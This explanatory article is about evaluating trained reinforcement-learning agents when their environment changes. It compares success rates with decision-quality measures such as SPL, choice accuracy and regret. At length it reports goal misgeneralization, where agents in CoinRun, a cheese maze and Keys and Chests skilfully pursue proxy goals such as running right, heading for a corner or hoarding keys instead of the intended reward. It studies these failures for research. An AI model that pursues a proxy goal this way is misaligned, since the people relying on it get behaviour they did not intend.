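# Task success and decision quality: evaluating trained agents when the configuration changes

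## What success rates and decision quality measure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated house or a web browser, and receives a numerical *reward* that depends on what it does. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Researchers then test the agent and commonly report its *success rate*, the share of test attempts in which it completes the task.

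*Decision quality* measures how good an agent's choices are compared with the best ones available, given what the agent could know. An agent can succeed while choosing badly, as when a robot goes through every room in the house to fetch a cup. Success and good choices often go together in the conditions in which an agent trained, but this can change when the furniture moves or a website gets a new layout. A crude rule that happened to produce good choices in training may still get the agent to its goal, but through worse choices.

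### Agents, episodes and configurations

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents in RandomMazes, an environment that generates square mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch of cells around it, moves one square at a time, and earns a fixed reward if it reaches the goal. One run through a maze is an *episode*, which ends at the goal or after 500 steps.

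The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting. It maps what the agent has observed to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. The *return* of an episode is the total reward the agent collects in it. Researchers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Without a discount, if the only reward is at the goal, an agent that takes 30 steps to reach it gets the same return as one that takes 12. Cobbe and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, which makes a reward of 1 worth about 0.970 after 30 steps and 0.988 after 12, so training favours the shorter route only slightly.

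A *configuration* is one specific setup of the environment, including its layout, object positions, rules and software version. Each maze in RandomMazes is a configuration, and people who work with games call it a "level" or "layout". *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formalises the idea by treating an environment as a family of decision problems indexed by a *context*, which may be a random seed, an identifying number or a list of parameters. The context can change only between episodes. It can affect where things start, how the world responds to actions, what the agent observes and what earns reward.

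A probability distribution over contexts determines how often each one comes up. In a test, this is the *evaluation distribution*, which specifies the configurations researchers test the agent on and how often each kind appears. The agent's overall score is an average over configurations, weighted by that distribution. Changing the distribution can therefore change the score even if the policy stays the same.

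### Where the test configurations come from

Much classical work in reinforcement learning tested agents in the same environment they had trained in. Such a test shows whether training worked, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that has memorized a sequence of moves from one that can navigate. Kirk and colleagues point to policies that did well under this protocol and then performed badly in slightly adjusted versions of the same environment.

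A more demanding test uses new configurations from the same source. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 mazes, the agents solved 92.1% of those mazes and 68.1% of new ones. With 128,000 training mazes, both figures were 99.1%. The *generalization gap* is the difference between training and test performance. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the test score, because an agent that moves at random has a gap of about zero.

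New mazes from the same generator share the regularities of the training mazes, though. Suppose the generator always puts the goal in the right-hand half. An agent that has learned to drift right may do well on a million new mazes, and researchers couldn't tell from the results that it ignores the goal. To find that out, they have to change the configurations deliberately, in this case by putting the goal on the left.

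How far the test configuration is from the training configurations also matters. Kirk and colleagues give the example of an agent that trains with either friction or gravity varying between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has met, but never together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 puts both values outside the training range, and they see no reason to expect an ordinary policy to cope with entirely unseen values. A failure there is therefore weaker evidence about how the agent chooses. They also criticize environments in which a random seed sets every factor at once, because a researcher cannot then change one factor while keeping the others fixed.

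Tests in new configurations are usually *zero-shot*, meaning the agent gets no further training in those configurations. Researchers need to state this condition because practice varies a good deal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the recommendations of a working group on navigation research, describes protocols that gave an agent anything from no prior exposure to the test building, to minutes of it, to days or weeks of training there. The working group recommends that researchers quantify and report that exposure.

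### Measuring success and measuring choices

A success rate depends on an exact rule for what counts as success. Anderson and colleagues recommend requiring a navigating agent to issue a special "done" action and judging its position at that moment. Otherwise an agent could get credit for passing near the goal by accident. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists a companion measure, the oracle success rate, which counts an episode as successful if the agent came close enough to the goal at any time. An agent with a high oracle success rate and a much lower ordinary one reaches the goal but fails to stop there, so the ordinary rate partly measures the agent's decision about when to stop.

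For the quality of the route, Anderson and colleagues proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. The fraction is the episode's *path efficiency*, which is 1 for a shortest path and 0.5 for a path twice that length. The maximum in the denominator keeps it from rising above 1.

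An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that succeeds every time by paths twice as long as necessary. Reporting the success rate alongside SPL distinguishes the two, since SPL divided by the success rate is the average path efficiency over the successful episodes.

Current results show why it is worth measuring success and decision quality separately. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 180 navigation tasks in Minecraft reconstructions of real places. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks with an SPL of 53.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9% with an SPL of 50.4%. On the tasks each one completed, however, Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the reference route, with an average path efficiency of 0.68 against Astra's 0.63. The two sets of completed tasks differ, and Astra's additional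 successes may include harder tasks, so the efficiency figures are not fully comparable. For the older Claude Opus 5, the success rate rose from 35.0% at the low setting to 50.6% at the max setting, while path efficiency on completed tasks more than doubled, from 0.22 to 0.48. The completed tasks differ here too, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes known faults in SPL. An agent that walks 30 metres and stops just outside the success radius scores zero, the same as an agent that never moves. SPL does not penalise turning on the spot. The same small detour lowers SPL less on a long route than on a short one, so values from datasets with very different path lengths are not comparable. SPL can also give the better route a lower score. As *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out,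 a route with tight turns can be slower or use more energy than a longer one, depending on how the robot moves.

*Choice accuracy* is the share of decision points at which the agent takes a best available action. A *decision point* is a state, such as a fork in a maze, in which the available actions lead to clearly different outcomes. Unlike path efficiency, which combines the results of many choices, choice accuracy scores each choice separately, and it works in tasks that have no path to measure. It requires a standard for which action is best, usually a *reference policy*, which is an optimal or near-optimal policy that a solver can often compute.

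Plain choice accuracy counts a disastrous error the same as a trivial one. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses a more general measure, defining an agent's quality as the sum of cᵢθᵢ over its decisions, where θᵢ is 1 if decision i was correct and cᵢ is a weight. With M decisions and every weight at 1/M, this is the proportion of correct decisions. The paper focuses on situations where nobody observes whether a decision was correct, such as when a coding agent changes a live website and only noisy measurements of user engagement come back. It derives upper and lower bounds on quality from the statistical evidence for and against each decision.

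*Regret* puts a size on the error. It is the best achievable return in a configuration minus the return the agent gets there. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write it as

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

where θ is the configuration, U_θ is the expected return in it, π is the agent's policy and π*_θ is a policy that is optimal for that configuration. They note that the optimal policy is generally unavailable, so most methods approximate regret. Regret is also only as sensitive as the reward behind it. Under the discount in RandomMazes, walking 30 steps where 12 would do gives a regret of about 0.018 on a reward of 1, which would be easy to overlook.

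Good decisions do not guarantee completion, either. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, 574 of 800 single-turn attempts reached an acceptable main decision, but 173 of those left the required actions incomplete. Another 14 attempts completed the actions without an acceptable decision, so neither measure can be inferred from the other.

### One hundred layouts

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in each of 100 layouts. Every layout has one fork, and at the fork the agent can see where both corridors lead. The agent always goes left. In 90 layouts, left is the best choice. In the other 10, the agent takes 30 steps when 12 would be enough, but it still reaches the goal.

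| Measure | All 100 layouts | 90 layouts where left is best | 10 layouts where right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choice accuracy | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| SPL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The overall SPL is (90 × 1 + 10 × 12/30) / 100 = 0.94. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good level in reasonably complex, unfamiliar environments, so 0.94 would look excellent. Yet the agent chooses wrongly in all 10 layouts that could reveal its habit. SPL falls to 0.4 in those layouts, but averaging obscures the drop because the habit is harmless in the other 90.

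The 10 layouts are *distinguishing configurations*, where the habit gives a worse result than pursuing the intended goal would. If they make up a share q of the test, this agent's choice accuracy is 1 − q and its SPL is 1 − 0.6q. With one such layout in a hundred, these are 99% and 0.994, but with fifty they fall to 50% and 0.70. The agent is the same in both cases, so a reported average depends on the mix of layouts in the test as well as on the agent.

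Another agent might have no habit but choose wrongly at random at one fork in ten, with each error adding the same detour. Over many layouts it would also average 90% and 0.94. In the layouts where right is best, however, its choice accuracy would be about 90%, while the always-left agent's is 0%. In a building where right is usually best, the agent with random errors would do nearly as well as before, and the always-left agent would be wrong most of the time. Only a separate result for the distinguishing configurations shows this difference.

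*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, with matched forks where the right decision is sometimes to continue and sometimes to stop. Pooled over 13 agents, accuracy was 92% where continuing was right and 19% where stopping was right. Each agent faced 146 decisions of the first type and 52 of the second, so overall accuracy was about 73%, which doesn't describe performance in either situation. The gap could be explained by a habit of continuing or by difficulty recognizing when to stop, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

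### Judging a choice by what the agent could know

In the 100 layouts, the agent could see where both corridors led. Suppose instead that it cannot, but has learned that the left corridor takes 10 steps nine times in ten and 50 steps when a door is locked, while the right corridor always takes 20. The left corridor averages 14 steps, so it is the better choice. One time in ten the door will be locked, and an agent that went right will seem to have made the better decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards as saying that judging a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome."

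People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew exactly the same in both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.81 when the man survived and 0.45 when he died, and the effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

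Baron and Hershey argue that information available only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. But they accept that if a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision-maker had reason to expect it. Researchers who test software agents need this evidence less than most judges, because they can usually record everything the agent observed.

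Comparing an agent with a reference policy can understate the quality of the agent's decisions if the reference policy had more information. Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) compares the agent's path with the shortest path on the complete map. An agent in an unfamiliar building does not have that map, and walking into a dead end may have been a sensible way to explore. This is presumably part of why Anderson and colleagues call SPL a stringent measure and suggest calibrating it on each dataset by measuring how well humans do.

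Beukman and colleagues describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, but the correct turn is left in one and right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. An agent that chooses by coin toss has an expected return of 0 in each maze, so its regret is 1 in each. An agent that always goes left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other, which also averages 1 if both mazes are equally common. The regret is large even though no policy can do better on average.

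*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits expected regret into two parts. One is the shortfall against the best single policy for the whole mix of configurations. The other is irreducible regret, which even that policy incurs because it cannot tell some configurations apart. In the T-mazes the shortfall is 0 and the irreducible regret is 1, so no single policy could have done better than the agent. In the 100 layouts the agent could see both corridors and could always have taken the shorter one, so the whole loss is shortfall.

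### Shortcut rules, missing skill and wrong goals

The always-left habit is an example of a *shortcut rule*: a learned rule that gives good actions in the training configurations for a reason that need not hold elsewhere. (The term has nothing to do with shorter routes. A shortcut rule often leads to a longer one.)

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain how such rules can survive training. Training selects a policy by its performance on the training data, so the training score does not distinguish between two policies that both do well there, however much they differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the learning system's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to learn the unintended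 rule fairly often, because it may rely on simpler features of the environment or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows this in a small grid world. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting, and then ran it for 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters fairly early, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

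An agent can do badly in a new configuration for different reasons. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles but followed the partner and kept collecting penalties. It did this even though it could observe the penalties and its training had only ever rewarded the correct order.

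The second result is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new configurations but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*. In training, the proxy goal called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal, but in the new configurations it does not. Langosco and colleagues found this in the platform game CoinRun, where they moved a coin and an agent ran past it. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want anything, and they acknowledge that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

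A low return or a high regret does not show which kind of failure has occurred. To find out, researchers have to look at what the agent's actions achieve and check whether it could have carried out the intended task in the new configuration. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. A better model would probably reduce failures of skill, but if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is systematically off, a better model can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent competently followed the wrong order and scored well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned it 0 or 1.

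## Moved coins and moved cheese

The best-known example of goal misgeneralization comes from the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents mostly ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

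In the training levels, an agent makes the same moves whether it is going for the coin or for the right-hand end, so a success rate from those levels doesn't distinguish the two goals. The test levels separate them only imperfectly, because an agent that simply runs right will hit many coins on the way.

### Two kinds of failure in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures separately from goal misgeneralization. They recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and so reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. They recorded goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end. Reaching the end takes the same jumping and dodging as in training, so an agent that gets there has evidently kept its skills.

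The two rates come from different levels, though. The capability failure rate comes from the training environments, where the coin usually lies at the end, and the goal misgeneralization rate comes from levels with randomly placed coins, so together they don't give a full breakdown of the test results. For example, neither rate would count an agent that died on its way to a coin in an awkward spot.

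The researchers also trained agents with randomly placed coins in some training levels. When 2% of the levels had them, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the rate further. Shah and colleagues replicated CoinRun with a different training algorithm and a network that has a memory. They placed every training coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agents then collected coins anywhere in the level. Both results show that these systems can learn to seek the coin, but when the coin never moved, nothing in training favoured seeking it over running right.

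### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that ignored the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it 55.50% of the time. The agent's success rate alone therefore doesn't show that it was going for the coin.

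With 50,000 levels the sampling error is about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference of 3.63 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the agent may not have been seeking the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that it had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and so survived to run into more coins. When they watched it play, it ran straight past coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

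The random program missed the coin in 44.5% of levels. The trained agent reduced that by only 3.63 points, or about 8%. Its 59% success rate doesn't show how small this improvement was without the random baseline for comparison.

The same agent with an invisible coin is a better comparison than the random program, which lacks the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The agent keeps all its skills but can touch the coin only by accident. When Shah and colleagues ran this test, the agents' reward, averaged over ten training runs, was nearly identical whether or not they could see the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would collect it, and their agents collected it more often, even when the coin had always been at the end in training. So their agents may have had some attraction to the coin, while Shah and colleagues' agents apparently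 had next to none.

Scores from different CoinRun papers are also hard to compare. Armstrong and colleagues say their figure is quite different from the one in the original paper, and one of the original researchers confirmed to them that the two teams used different baselines.

### "Move right" or "move to the wall"

An agent that runs past the coin could be pursuing more than one proxy goal. It might be going right for as long as it can, or heading for the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

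Each agent in this experiment has an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. To see what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, which the critic had learned to value, but the actor had learned to move right and continued past it.

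The standard for decision quality has to come from outside the agent's own training, so the agent's critic can't replace a reference policy. The critic is convenient because it is trained along with the agent and estimates the value of every state. But in CoinRun it would have assigned high values as the agent ran past the coin and up to the wall.

An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide too. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent for its next move whenever its action probabilities showed that it was unsure. Across 1,000 test levels, asking for help got it more coins. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already made its mistake, and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

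Trinh and colleagues then trained separate controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. A controller given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the agent's internal representation of the image asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

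If that is right, it complicates the usual description of CoinRun as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues use that term only when the agent is capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well. An agent that has never learned to pick out a coin might need more tuning than that. Its failure would then be partly a failure of perception, although its choices would be just as bad.

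Deciding that an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal usually comes down to watching it. Langosco and colleagues propose a calculation that could replace this judgement. It compares two explanations of a path τ. Either an agent with some goal R produced it, or a "device" d did, meaning a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

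p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible devices d

Here η is the weight each goal or device has before anyone sees the path. If the agent's reward is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev, its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led directly to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it could not settle the question for CoinRun.

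### The maze with cheese

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in a generated maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random locations, the mouse still went to that corner.

They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top right, using a larger region for each new agent. The larger the region, the more often the agent found cheese in the rest of the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

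*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the choices of one of these agents, trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The paper defines a *decision square* as the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner diverge. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and a mouse that reaches the cheese might have been heading for either the cheese or the corner.

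A decision square is a convenient decision point because the best action needs no solver. Only the cheese earns reward, so the mouse should always turn towards it. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which rebuilds the task with simpler mazes, likewise treats a shortest path to the cheese as optimal.)

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 mazes, then discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the 5-by-5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239. It usually got the cheese even when that meant leaving the path to the corner, so it did not simply prefer the corner. In some mazes it went to neither.

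The 71.4% only approximates choice accuracy, because the researchers recorded whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. The mouse samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, so it could turn the right way there and still fail to reach the cheese.

### What predicts the mouse's choice

To find out when the mouse goes for the cheese, Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

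P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃))

The features x₁ to x₃ were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The researchers fitted the weights b on 80% of the mazes, predicted the outcomes in the other 20%, and repeated this with ten different splits. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

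The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when any of these distances was short. The effect of the number of steps is expected, because discounting makes a distant reward worth less. Part of this effect may also come from randomness in the mouse's actions, which gives it more chances to wander off on a longer path. The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain, because the mouse cannot walk through walls and an agent that only weighed discounted rewards would ignore that distance.

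An earlier online post by the same researchers, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), shows two mazes that illustrate how much the corner matters. The mouse makes a four-square detour for the cheese in one maze but won't make a two-square detour in the other, apparently because the cheese there is further from the top-right corner.

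The post also contains a first version of the regression, which led to a dispute about the statistics. That version had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner. It correctly predicted 83.3% of the outcomes in 2,000 held-out mazes, against 69.1% for always guessing cheese. The fourth feature had a puzzling weight, which implied that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was further from the corner. Used on its own, the feature implied the opposite.

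A reader, Dan Braun, warned in a comment that the weights of correlated features are unreliable and that even their signs can be misleading. If two distances nearly always rise and fall together, few mazes separate their effects. The regression can then give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight without predicting much worse.

The researchers confirmed that two of their main predictors, the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, were strongly correlated. They then refitted the model on 200 random subsets of the features. The weights of these two distances never changed sign, and the weight of the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign only a few times. The weights of the other features changed sign often, including that of the puzzling fourth feature, which the researchers attributed to a statistical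 artifact and dropped.

One of the three surviving predictors, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, is still in doubt because it did not help in some of the regressions on a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues nevertheless rely on this distance when they conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence is better for the other two predictors, the number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner.

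A regression shows only correlation, but Mini and colleagues also intervened in the network. They found 11 of the 128 channels in one layer whose activity follows the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced that activity with what the network produces in a different maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

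The mouse's network therefore encodes where the cheese is, and this affects which way the mouse turns. Trinh and colleagues found no comparable sign of the coin in their CoinRun agent. The difference may come from training, where the mouse had to find cheese that could be anywhere in a small region, while the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level.

### The gem or the line

The coin and cheese experiments tested whether an agent pursued an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent pursued an object's colour or its shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze, and then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way,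 so the preference for colour over shape is clear.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it. This made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. They built a simpler 5-by-5 maze where the objects stayed visible and trained over 1,000 agents in it.

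They measured skill by episode length, since a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96. They measured preference separately, by the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. They also ran a version of the invisible-coin test, in which an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

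Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers made the line green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the agent receives red, green and blue as separate channels. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the red channel would go to the yellow gem rather than a green line, because a pure green line does not appear in that channel. An agent that relied on the green channel could find either object.

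Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation by having agents choose between a red line and a green one, and the agents split roughly evenly. Those choices accounted for about half of the variation in how the same agents chose between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so the channel explains much but not all of the apparent preference for colour. The agents all went through the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial values and the training levels.

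The researchers then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Some agents behaved unlike any of the others. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when it had to choose between two lines that each used a single colour channel, such as a red line and a green line.

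The researchers searched 22 measurements per agent for oddities, so it is not surprising that they found some. But each measurement covers 1,000 levels, so the oddities are real properties of those agents and not noise. They are also easy to miss, because most experiments on trained agents in this field use far fewer than 512 training runs. If one run in 512 produces an agent like Agent-439, a team that trains 20 agents has about a 4% chance of seeing one.

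### Whether the agent could have known the goal

One can object that these agents made no mistake, because the designers never specified which goal they meant. This seems right for the gem and the line, since neither object had ever earned the agent a reward and nothing in its training favoured shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The 89% measures a tendency, which is an error rate only if someone has decided which object is correct.

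The designers of CoinRun did specify a goal, since the reward function gives reward only for the coin. But the rewards the agent received in training fitted "go to the right-hand end" equally well. Shah and colleagues call this kind of feedback underspecified, as opposed to incorrect. An agent that runs past the coin has not reasoned badly, given what its training could have taught it. The fault lies in the combination of training levels and learning system. Anyone who intends to use the agent still needs to know that it will run past coins.

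The objection also suggests a remedy, telling the agent what the reward was for. Armstrong and colleagues did this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm. Their agent explored 50 test levels without reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for. A person could then pick the right one by comparing two images. After further training on that hypothesis in the test environment, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that pursued both hypotheses at once, without this help, got it in 65.42%. Neither result is zero-shot, and for comparison, the random program got the coin in 55.50% of levels.

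Ambiguity doesn't explain every case. In the maze with the 5-by-5 region, as a commenter on the post pointed out, going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward in training, because the cheese could be in any of 25 places. The mouse still learned to head towards the corner. But going to the top right and then to any nearby cheese would have worked throughout training, which weakens this evidence. Shah and colleagues' agent is a clearer case, since it kept collecting shields even though its training had rewarded it for apples and never for shields. Similarly, in Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, only opening chests earned a reward, but the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

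## Keys, chests and the layouts that expose a wrong goal

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, an agent with the wrong goal often missed the reward. Such an agent can also collect every reward, so that its only failing is that it takes too long. This can happen in Keys and Chests, the key-collecting game from Langosco and colleagues. The agent moves through a maze and adds keys to its inventory by walking onto them. Walking onto a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

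In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. That goal works well when keys are scarce and chests are plentiful. They suggest that the agent may have learned it partly because picking up keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

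The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. That drop alone is weak evidence of bad choices, because the number of chests that any agent could open may differ between the two kinds of maze. It is better to compare the agent's return in each maze with the best return available in that maze.

### Every chest open, and return still lost

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilds the game on a 13-by-13 grid. Its test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, and an episode ends when the agent has opened all three chests or after 128 steps. If the agent opens them at steps s₁, s₂ and s₃, its return is

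γ^(s₁−1) + γ^(s₂−1) + γ^(s₃−1)

where γ is the discount factor, 0.999 in both versions of the game. Suppose the best possible route opens the chests at steps 8, 16 and 24. A second agent gathers all ten keys before the last chest and opens the chests at steps 20, 50 and 100.

| | Chests opened | Return with γ = 0.999 | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | 3 of 3 | 2.955 | 2.586 |
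| All ten keys first | 3 of 3 | 2.839 | 1.807 |
| Regret of the second agent | | 0.116 | 0.779 |

Both agents complete the task, but the second takes four times as long. The regret of this slower behaviour depends on the discount factor: it is 4% of the best return under the one the researchers used, and 30% under a discount factor of 0.99.

The time limit affects return much more than discounting does. With γ at 0.999, a chest opened on the last step is still worth 0.88, so delay reduces a chest's value by at most 12%. But if the second agent needed 140 steps to reach its last chest, the episode would end first, and its regret would rise from 0.12 to 1.02. A large fall in average return in this game therefore means that agents left chests unopened. Researchers would have to look at step counts or the number of keys collected to find agents that open every chest by a wasteful route.

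Scoring individual choices is harder than in the cheese maze because picking up a second key before opening the first chest can be the right decision, for example if the agent then reaches the first chest two steps later but the second ten steps earlier. The researchers wrote a solver that finds the shortest distance between every pair of objects, calculates the step counts for every order in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests, and keeps the order with the highest return. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ordered choices of keys, 6 orders for the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. That makes 21,600 sequences per maze, which a computer can check quickly.

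### Levels that distinguish two goals

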